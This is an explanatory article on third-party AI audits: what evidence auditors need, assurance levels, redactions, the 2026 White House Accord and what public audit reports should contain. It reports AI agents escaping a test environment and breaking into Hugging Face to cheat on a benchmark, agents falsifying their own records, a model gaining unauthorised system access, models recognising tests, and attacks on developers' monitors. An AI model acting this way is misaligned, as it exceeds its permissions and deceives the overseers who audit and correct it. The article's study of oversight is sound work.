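# Disclosure of third-party AI audit evidence and the limits of public input

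## What is a third-party AI audit, and who sees its evidence?

A third-party AI audit is an examination of a company that builds AI systems (the developer) by an outside body. The auditor checks the developer's claims or practices against evidence and reaches its own conclusion. The developer holds nearly all of that evidence, including internal records, test results, access to the models, and answers from staff. Some of it would help attackers or competitors if it became public, so somebody has to decide how much the auditor sees and how much of that reaches anyone else. Arguments about these audits mostly concern what auditors should see, what the public should see, and under what conditions public comments change a decision.

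### Audits, tests, scores and certificates

People in the field use the word "audit" loosely. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, Bogen (2025) complained that auditing, evaluation, assurance and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) are often treated as the same thing, although the people who call for them want different results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms more exactly. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated amount of computing power. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. In an audit, which can include both, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, so that others can be confident that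 the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets the standards that apply to it. For developers of the most capable ("frontier") systems, the paper's definition also requires deep and secure access to information that is not public.

A developer's own testing can be thorough, and its staff know the system better than any outsider. But the company also wants to ship the product. Brundage and colleagues describe how this puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. Hiring an outside firm does not guarantee independence. Bogen judges independence by who controls which systems are examined, what questions the assessor may ask and how the findings are disclosed. If the client controls all three, an outside audit is close to self-assessment.

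A benchmark score, which is narrower still, is a model's result on a fixed set of questions or tasks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has warned against relying on such scores. "A safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it," the company wrote in a post quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Its example was a test that counts refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on it but fail a user in crisis. An auditor treats the score as one item of evidence and starts by checking what the test measured and whether the developer ran other tests that it did not report.

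Certification is a body's decision that an organisation or product meets a written standard. The decision is a yes or a no, whereas an audit can end in a qualified judgement with reasons. In standards work, accreditation is recognition that a certifier or auditor is competent. In education and health care, it means approval of the college or hospital itself, so anyone who proposes "accreditation" for AI has to say whether they mean approval of the auditor or of the developer.

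Audits also vary in how much auditors must trust the company, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at level one, recommended level two as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and judged levels three and four not yet feasible.

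### One claim, from the developer to the public

A developer might claim that its monitoring would catch a model acting against instructions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) made a similar claim in August 2026. A risk report is a developer's own written argument about how much danger its models pose. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, this one is 186 pages long and covers three kinds of danger. One is misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's argument about misalignment consists of eight claims. The fifth is that catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated" if it comes from misalignment the company knows about, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors models used inside the company. It covers automated review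 of their activity after the fact, tests of how well that review works, measures that block an action outright, and a list of limitations.

Each part of such a claim needs its own evidence. In a hypothetical case, a monitor reads 90 per cent of what the models do and flags 80 per cent of the violations in what it reads. It then catches 72 per cent of all violations, or fewer if the models misbehave more often in the activity it does not read. A developer that published only the 80 per cent figure would mislead its readers, even though the figure is true. Auditors would call the missing figure material because it would change a reader's conclusion or the reader's confidence in it.

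METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". This gave them a fuller account of Anthropic's monitoring than the public version did, but not the underlying logs. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do such harm, and gave less credit to the safeguards. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

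So the withheld examples were material, and the public knows this only because METR said so. Someone who reads both documents can learn which conclusion the missing evidence supports but cannot check it. Even this much is public only because Anthropic let the review appear without redactions, though it had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it.

Anthropic did redact the next report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR had much better access this time, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Better access for the auditor does not automatically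 give the public more to read. When a passage is redacted, its removal is marked, so readers at least know that something is missing. They have no reason to ask about an omission, where the developer or auditor leaves evidence out without marking the gap.

### Four audiences

Different people can use the same piece of evidence for different things. An auditor with a monitoring log and some access to the system can check the log by rerunning the detection test, planting its own violations, asking why a month of records is missing and interviewing the engineer who wrote the filter. But an auditor usually cannot compel anyone to cooperate. If the developer refuses, the auditor can withdraw or, if its contract allows, report the refusal.

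Regulators can use audit evidence to compel companies to act where the law gives them that power. Brundage and colleagues propose sending full, unredacted audit reports to company boards and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, with summaries or redacted versions for everybody else. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* describes a looser arrangement that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, floated in an October interview. Auditors could report to corporate boards, and government officials would keep the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. That works only if officials can get the evidence themselves, because a regulator who relies on the board to disclose problems knows little more than the public does.

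Members of the general public, including customers, investors, journalists and voters, can use evidence to judge the developer, but few of them could interpret a raw monitoring log. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more cannot replace auditing, because many details are legitimately confidential and the rest need expert reading. They still think developers could and should publish more than they do. For now, the public sees only what each developer and auditor agree to publish. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, evaluators say no standard governs what their reports include. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, called transparency "quite poor overall right now".

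The people invited to comment are often the same people in a different role. Public comment is a formal invitation to anyone to respond in writing to a proposal before a decision. To argue about that decision, commenters need the proposal itself, and they need the evidence while the decision is still open. In a 2026 dispute in Washington, outsiders could object to the secrecy of the rules for frontier models but could not dispute their contents, because they had no text to read. The administration met the leading developers over the rules that August, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that it was not publishing them, which annoyed smaller AI companies. The following month a coalition asked for their release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), arguing that Congress, then working on its own AI legislation, needed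 full access to the framework.

### Why disclosure became disputed in 2026

In July 2026 an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out long tasks on its own, escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. It was trying to do well on a cybersecurity benchmark. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the security researcher Alan Woodward, who rejected the word "rogue" because the agent had a task and cheated to complete it. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company* reports that OpenAI later published a 37-page account and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents. Two members of Congress cited the breach when they introduced a bill to require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models.

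Outsiders relied heavily on the developers' own searches to learn about these events, and one of those searches was incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and disclosed them on July 30. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. This is decent evidence that preparing for an audit can uncover problems before the auditor reviews anything.

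By then the leading developers were promising more outside scrutiny. In mid-September Anthropic announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as embedded evaluators, with access like an employee's. NPR noted that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. In October Anthropic gave similar access to six people from METR, on terms that let them publish without its approval but allow it to make certain redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their reasoned conclusions. Whether this is convincing depends on how freely the evaluators can work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to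 its models* reports that researchers and evaluators had already voiced concern that developers could steer reviews by limiting publication and controlling access.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* lists its four layers. Each company should run internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" should assess the same thing. An independent committee of the board should oversee the reports from both.

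This was a change of course for the administration. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reported that officials had distrusted the groups best placed to do such reviews, partly because of their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. The commitment is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* quotes a line from the text that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

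The signatories endorsed outside review but did not name the auditors, set technical standards for what an auditor must test, or create a government certification. The companies agreed to meet regularly and develop standards among themselves. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, saw a loophole in this and asked who audits the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a stake in the answer, but people without a stake have raised the same point. Brundage and colleagues had already proposed an accreditation programme for AI auditors and an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American listed companies.

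The four layers are no clearer about who reads the result. The only reader they specify is the board committee, which is inside the developer. They do not mention regulators, the public or anyone who might wish to comment on the standards that the companies are to write. However, Trump set up a task force in October, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it the job of leading engagement with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. That engagement may be useful, but it is not a formal invitation to comment on a proposal before a decision.

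Deadlines were announced on December 3, after the task force met the six companies. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and by the same day each company will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. In September, the auditor's job was to assess whether a company's controls work. Under the December statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies will form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". This could mean the same thing, or it could mean that the auditor does part of the developer's own monitoring and so ends up checking its own work. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House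 says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, and none of the dated commitments concerns publication.

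## What evidence does an auditor need from a developer?

Auditors that companies hire under the Accord will have to ask for specific things, such as a login, a log file or an hour with an engineer. Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of information that a developer could give an auditor access to, including casual conversations with employees. No single kind is enough to settle a substantial claim. An auditor who has the model but no records can find out how it behaves in a test, but not what the company does with it. If the auditor has only the records, they must rely on the company's description of a system that no outsider has examined.

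### Questioning the model and looking inside it

The most basic evidence comes from query, or black-box, access, which lets the auditor send the model inputs and read its outputs. A single success proves that a model can, say, write working attack code, but even a hundred failures are much weaker evidence that it can't, because no list of questions covers everything users might type, and the model may have refused to do something it was able to do. Auditors can separate refusal from inability if the developer gives them access to a "helpful-only" version that wasn't trained to refuse, switches off the filters around the model and shows them the model's written reasoning. A model may also behave well because it has recognised the test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research,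 an evaluator, raised this concern about the low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In early 2024, outside audits of the leading systems still relied mostly on queries. Google had said while lobbying the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued the opposite in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Auditors find only the failures that their own queries provoke, and a developer who knows the queries can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. No finite number of queries can guarantee that a system has no failures. Later that year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended query access as the minimum for any audit, since it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. Both papers can be right, because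 auditors need query access but also need more than that for most safety claims.

With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer), and can train it further. Further training is a good test of a developer's claim to have removed a dangerous ability, because researchers have almost entirely undone such safety measures with a small number of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues give the example of a claim that a model does not adjust its answers to flatter the user's politics. Queries could support this claim only one example at a time. Finding that nothing in the model's activations distinguished conservative users from liberal ones would be much stronger evidence. Checkpoints, the versions that a developer saves during training, let the auditor compare the model before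 and after a safety measure. But methods for reading activations are imperfect, and even a perfect reading would not show which version the company deployed or who may use it.

### Data, logs, documents and people

An auditor with the training data can check whether the developer filtered out dangerous material, and whether test questions leaked into the data and inflated the model's scores. Casper and colleagues cite searches of widely used datasets that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content others had overlooked. A clean dataset does not prove that the model lacks a dangerous ability, because the model may have learned it by combining information from harmless sources.

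Evaluation data means the questions, settings, transcripts and results of the developer's own tests, including those it did not publish. An auditor can use these to detect cherry-picking, or a test that the developer ran only with the filters on. Some developers provide far less. Charnock and colleagues count a yes-or-no attestation as the minimum, and mention one in which OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An attestation gives the auditor no data to check, though it does identify someone to hold responsible if it proves false.

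Logs of internal use record what people asked a model to do, what it did and which tools it used. Auditors need them to check claims about what has already happened inside a company. They omit activity that nobody logged, and a model with enough access could alter them. Information about internal use was central to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models to study what the agents could do and what they might attempt. Whether an attempt would succeed depended on each company's monitoring and security, which METR could not determine by testing the models. METR concluded, partly from non-public information from the companies, that agents could plausibly start small operations of this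 kind but could not make them hard to stop.

A developer can give an auditor a description of a safeguard, its performance figures, or access to the safeguard itself. For a filter, the useful figures are the share of harmful cases it catches and the share of its alarms that are correct. Direct access lets the auditor attack the filter separately from the model and see which of them stopped a harmful request, but it does not show whether anybody reads the alarms. Incident records help with this because the auditor can compare what staff did after a failure with what the company's procedure required. A single incident can also refute a claim that a safeguard has never failed. A short list of incidents is weak evidence that failures are rare, since the company may have missed others.

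An auditor can use governance documents, such as release checklists, decision records and board minutes, to establish who approved a release, when, and which test results they had. These documents are good evidence that a rule existed but weaker evidence that people followed it. Staff can fill that gap because they know about undocumented shortcuts, though they also forget things, protect colleagues and speak less freely when a manager is present. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR had already used interviews, along with internal documents and written answers, in its review of an Anthropic risk report.

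### How much the auditor takes on trust

An audit's conclusions about one model may not hold for the whole company. For example, the auditor might find the main product well controlled while an internal model with wider permissions runs under weak safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and their four AI Assurance Levels partly measure how many such errors an auditor can rule out. Each level adds access and time to the one below it. The costs are very rough estimates, and the last column gives Brundage and colleagues' view as of January 2026.

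| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor assumes | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several model versions, with reasoning and output probabilities; control over filters; a few internal documents and written statements from management | Company statements are largely true | Now |
| 2: moderate assurance | Months at least; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; computing records; safety documents; incident information; interviews across departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment in methods and protection of secrets |
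| 3: high assurance | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full internals of all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system, process or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high assurance | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; checks on hardware; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Almost nothing about the company's honesty | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

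Brundage and colleagues recommend level one as the minimum for frontier AI in general and level two as the goal for the leading developers. At level one, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of queries turned up no sign of a given ability. They admit that this level would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. At level two, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests and confirms that the model under audit is the one customers use. These checks would expose sloppy work and selective reporting, but probably not a well-organised fraud. Levels three and four are not yet feasible, and the dates Brundage and colleagues gave for them depended on large investments starting soon.

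METR's access inside Anthropic since October looks closer to level two than to level three, where auditors could examine anything. Its six staff there see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but Reuters reports that they still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

In the same month, Charnock and colleagues proposed a different scale for outside tests of dangerous capabilities. They distinguish access to the model, information about it and time to work, each of which a developer can grant or restrict. At the lowest level, evaluators can query the model and receive minimal information about it. The middle level adds limited access to the model's internals and substantial information, and the highest gives full access to the internals and comprehensive information. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun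 failed ones. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

The terms for levels of access are still unsettled. Charnock and colleagues use "grey-box" access to mean a partial view of the model's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating incidents, uses the same term to mean logs, prompts and records of tool use, without any internals. Two auditors could both honestly report grey-box access after seeing entirely different evidence. More internal access also cannot fully replace watching a system in public use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that does not appear in controlled tests.

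### Testing one claim

Suppose a developer claims that its monitors catch at least 70 per cent of serious violations by models working inside the company. To test this claim, the auditor would compare a list of all internal runs with a list of those the monitors read. The auditor would also plant violations among ordinary work, count how many the monitors flag, and check that staff looked at the flags.

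A test with 50 planted violations would be too small to confirm that the monitor in the earlier example passes. That monitor read 90 per cent of activity and caught 72 per cent of all violations. If its detection rate was estimated from 40 flags on 50 planted violations, the true rate could be anywhere between about 67 and 89 per cent, and the share of all violations caught could be as low as 60 per cent. The auditor would have to plant many more violations before endorsing the claim.

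Other evidence could undermine the developer's claim that its monitoring works, such as an incident report about a violation that the monitors checked but did not flag, records showing that a research team's tools bypass the monitors, or logs of many alerts that staff closed unread. The developer also holds this evidence but has less reason to volunteer it.

To find out whether something is missing, auditors can compare records that different people keep for different purposes. If computing bills show a million hours of chip time for the model and the logged runs account for 880,000, the developer has to explain the other 120,000. The auditor could also pick a hundred pieces of code that models wrote and look for the run behind each one, or ask engineers about the last incident they remember and check whether it is in the incident file. These checks work only if the missing activity left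 a trace somewhere. Brundage and colleagues recommend several checks of this kind, using computing records, random samples of logs and protected channels for whistleblowers, among other sources. They also want auditors to count it against a company if it refuses access without adequate justification, as auditors do in other fields.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had to solve this problem after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven agreed questions about what the agents did and why. Its scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of the company's own inquiry. Three researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits.

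On the first visit, at the end of July, OpenAI gave the auditors about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. They asked for more and received about 200 others, along with a full copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate. The copy arrived late on the last day. In their first report to OpenAI, the auditors wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. They then proposed a broader set of data, but said they would continue with what they had if they could state its limits clearly. OpenAI chose to continue because the broader set would take a lot of extra time to put together.

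On their second visit, in early August, the researchers checked how complete the transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the researchers traced only three of those to an agent. OpenAI did the same with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. It estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity.

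OpenAI then collected a more complete set of transcripts and invited the researchers back in mid-August. It gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board, which brought their total to about 1,300, allowing for overlap. They drew another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but because individual transcripts had gaps, they could read only a little over 90 per cent of it.

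The additional transcripts changed the findings as well as the researchers' confidence in them. The researchers did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. At least 96 transcripts contained clear examples, all of them small and obvious tests, though METR could not rule out subtler ones. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the researchers would have seen less than a third of the activity without knowing how much was missing.

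The researchers still could not question the main model, which OpenAI had withdrawn even from its own staff. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request data. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These agents made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time, and they often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR did not catch them lying but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

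OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. Fortune (2026) reported that the 91-page analysis came out on the same day as OpenAI's own account, which METR had not seen beforehand and did not check.

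The researchers also revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. In a footnote, they explain that METR depends on good working relationships with developers and that they worried about discouraging companies from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents. These concerns affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims. METR made a similar admission about its *Frontier Risk Report* in May. The footnote is unusually frank, but readers still cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

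### Objections to wide access

Developers worry that auditors will carry their secrets to rivals. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion in October included barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, and having employees observe embedded teams as they work. The ban would shrink an already small pool of experts. Observation seems worse, because staff will speak less freely to evaluators while a colleague watches. It also conflicts with the advice of Brundage and colleagues, who want test environments that the developer cannot observe, so that it cannot prepare its models for the test.

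Anthropic says it withholds model architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when a question requires them. Anthropic accepts that evaluators need to see how it trained its models and how the safeguards work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), so the dispute is over how much more it should share. Casper and colleagues answer the general worry about leaks with the good point that developers regularly recruit researchers from one another, and those researchers may carry more know-how to a competitor than an auditor would.

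METR has published the precautions it takes to protect confidential information, as of February 2026. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers working on its evaluation can generate or read its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses, and warns staff about less obvious leaks, such as a revealing meeting title on a room-booking screen or a bet on a prediction market. It also restricts which devices and programs can reach its systems, and it commissions security tests at least once a year. This is METR's own description, so a developer would want to verify it.

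There is also a security objection to giving auditors access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can sometimes work out a model's size and design from its output probabilities, and that leaked details of a filter's weaknesses would help attackers. Auditors could instead run their analyses through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues support this but concede that nobody has fully worked out how to make such an interface both flexible and secure. Auditors could also work in a secure room on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI systems could summarise material too sensitive for auditors to read. METR's trouble with its own AI analysts is a reason for caution about this approach, especially if the developer supplies the AI.

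Supporting an evaluation also takes staff time. Staff have to set up accounts, prepare documents and answer questions, often just before a release, and a longer evaluation may delay that release. Charnock and colleagues propose common standards to reduce negotiation, and a single member of staff to coordinate each evaluation. At OpenAI, nine researchers spoke with the METR and Redwood team in some depth while the company was still conducting its own investigation of the incident. They spent some of that time explaining how OpenAI had selected the early, partial sets of transcripts. A fuller set at the start might have made a return visit unnecessary.

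## What should a public audit report contain?

Most readers of an audit report will never see the logs or meet the engineers, so the report has to contain enough detail for them to tell how far its conclusion applies and what could have biased it. Several groups proposed minimum contents for such reports in 2025 and 2026, and their lists overlap a good deal.

### What the auditor tested

A report should start with the exact version of the system, the dates of the tests and the safeguards that were active. Developers change their models often, so a result for one version may not hold for the next. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It warns about reports that give results only for models with safeguards on, because those results stop holding once someone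 bypasses the safeguards. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* gives its assessment window as February 16 to March 16, 2026, so readers can tell that the assessment predates the summer's incidents.

The scope section should also list what the auditor left out and why. Brundage and colleagues give three possible reasons: the auditor lacked time or money, the subject did not apply, or the developer refused access. A reader would worry far more about a refusal than about a subject that did not apply. The report should describe the access the auditor had, since a week of queries supports a much weaker conclusion than two months of examining the logs.

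Auditors should set their questions before they see any results, because otherwise they can choose whichever question the results answer most favourably. Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union recommend this in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They also recommend that evaluators record each change of method during testing, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A developer can call almost any score reassuring unless the report states which score would have shown the dangerous ability to be present or absent, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend.

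The description of methods should cover the number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how hard the testers tried to get the model to perform. Small changes in method can matter. When OpenAI tested its o3 model on the public benchmark ProtocolQA, it replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. This may well have improved the test, but readers can't sensibly compare the new scores with the old ones unless the developer documents the change.

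A public audit report should give a margin of error for its results. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance published by Canada's industry ministry, points out that a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly may be no worse than one that answers 87, because their margins of error overlap. The report should also describe its limitations specifically. "An AI model graded the answers and we checked 30 of them by hand" lets the reader judge how much to discount the result, which "our tests have limitations" does not.

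### Money, disagreements and repairs

Readers should learn who chose the auditor, who paid, and whether the payment depended on the findings. Brundage and colleagues think payment should never depend on the findings, but they point out that an auditor on a fixed fee may still want the next contract. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees counts as a threat to its independence. There are so few frontier developers that AI auditors may be unable to stay below such a limit, which makes disclosure more important. Auditors can also depend on developers for things other than money. METR is funded by donations, but developers give it access to models and free use of them. Its policy is to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it could not remove.

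Individual auditors can have conflicts of interest too, since many AI experts own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which rates Google among other developers, has a good example of a conflict disclosure in a footnote. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. According to the footnote, the team had finished scoring by then, Klyman took no further part, and a co-author reviewed his contributions.

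The developer should have a chance to correct factual errors in a draft. If it still disagrees with a finding, the report should include its objection and the auditor's answer. Otherwise readers cannot tell an undisputed finding from one the auditor softened after an argument.

Finally, the report should state what the developer has fixed and whether the auditor tested the fixes. In March and October 2026, METR published accounts of two three-week exercises in which researchers attacked the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and then OpenAI. The researchers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. Readers need to know which vulnerabilities remain unfixed, though an auditor may have good reason to wait for a fix before describing a vulnerability in detail.

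### One finding, written twice

Here is an invented finding about a coding assistant, first in a form that a reader cannot assess:

> An independent audit confirmed that the assistant refuses 96 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks. The auditor suggested some improvements, and the company is making them.

The second version describes the same audit:

> From 2 to 13 November the auditor tested version 4.1 of the assistant, with the filter that customers get. The auditor wrote the requests and the grading rules beforehand. The assistant refused 192 of 200 requests for help with cyberattacks (96 per cent; 95 per cent confidence interval 92 to 98). The auditor then took 40 new requests and reworded each one up to ten times. Fourteen of the 40 produced working help (35 per cent; interval 22 to 50). The developer disputes three of the 14 successes because textbooks contain similar code.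 The auditor counted them because the assistant had adapted the code to a particular target. The developer changed the filter on 20 November. When the auditor retried the 14 requests, three still worked. The auditor has not tested the changed filter with new requests. The developer refused access to the unfiltered version that its own staff use, citing security. The developer chose the auditor and paid a fixed fee of $400,000. One of the four people on the audit team worked for the developer until 2025 and did not grade answers.

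The 96 per cent figure is accurate in both versions, but it applies to people who ask once and give up. Someone willing to reword a request succeeds about a third of the time. The sample of 40 requests is small, but even the lower end of the interval is far above the 4 per cent that a reader of the first version would expect. The second version also shows that nobody outside the company has tested the assistant its staff use. None of this would help an attacker much, because the report omits the wording that worked.

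### Where the proposals differ

In June 2025, METR published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, which gives its views on the information developers should disclose so that outsiders can see those risks. The STREAM standard followed in August and is also mainly for developers, who can use it as a checklist for the reports they publish with new models. It has 28 criteria, some of them alternatives, and its designers consulted 23 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society.

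*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends that reports include the circumstances of an audit as well as its technical results. It lists six kinds of information to report: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they evaluated it, what access and resources they had, who selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout.

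| Item | McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | Staufer and colleagues (Audit Cards) | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the report | One test of a model | Any evaluation | A company's safety practices |
| System and safeguards | Exact version; safeguards active during the test | Model or wider system; access with or without safeguards | Scope, with exclusions and reasons |
| Auditor's access | No item | Type of access, time, computing power, funding | Level of assurance; refusals |
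| Uncertainty | Margins of error; number of runs | Assumptions and limitations | Reservations about each conclusion |
| Disagreements | Notable disputes over interpretation | Independent review; a route for corrections | The company's responses |
| Payment and conflicts | No item | How the developer chose and paid the auditor | Financial ties and shareholdings |
| Repairs | No item | No item | Auditor's recommendations |
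| When findings expire | Predictions of near-term performance | Conditions that make the findings obsolete | Changes that would invalidate the conclusion |

The proposals agree that a public audit report should cover scope, methods and limitations. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because STREAM and *Audit Cards* each share two authors with Brundage and colleagues' paper.

Most of the differences come from the kind of report each group had in mind. STREAM reasonably has no item on payment, because a developer that publishes its own test has no outside auditor to pay. But an outside auditor who followed STREAM alone could meet every criterion while owning shares in the developer. All three are weakest on repairs. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to recommend remedies, but a reader also needs to know whether the developer adopted them.

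The sources differ more seriously over how much of this the public should get. Brundage and colleagues would give outsiders at least a standard summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusions, which the company could write itself if the auditor attested that it was fair. McCaslin and colleagues expect the details to be public unless they are dangerous, in which case an independent body should see them and add a statement to the report. ISED also starts from maximum transparency. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details with government institutes, but argues that publication would let a wider range of experts improve the methods.

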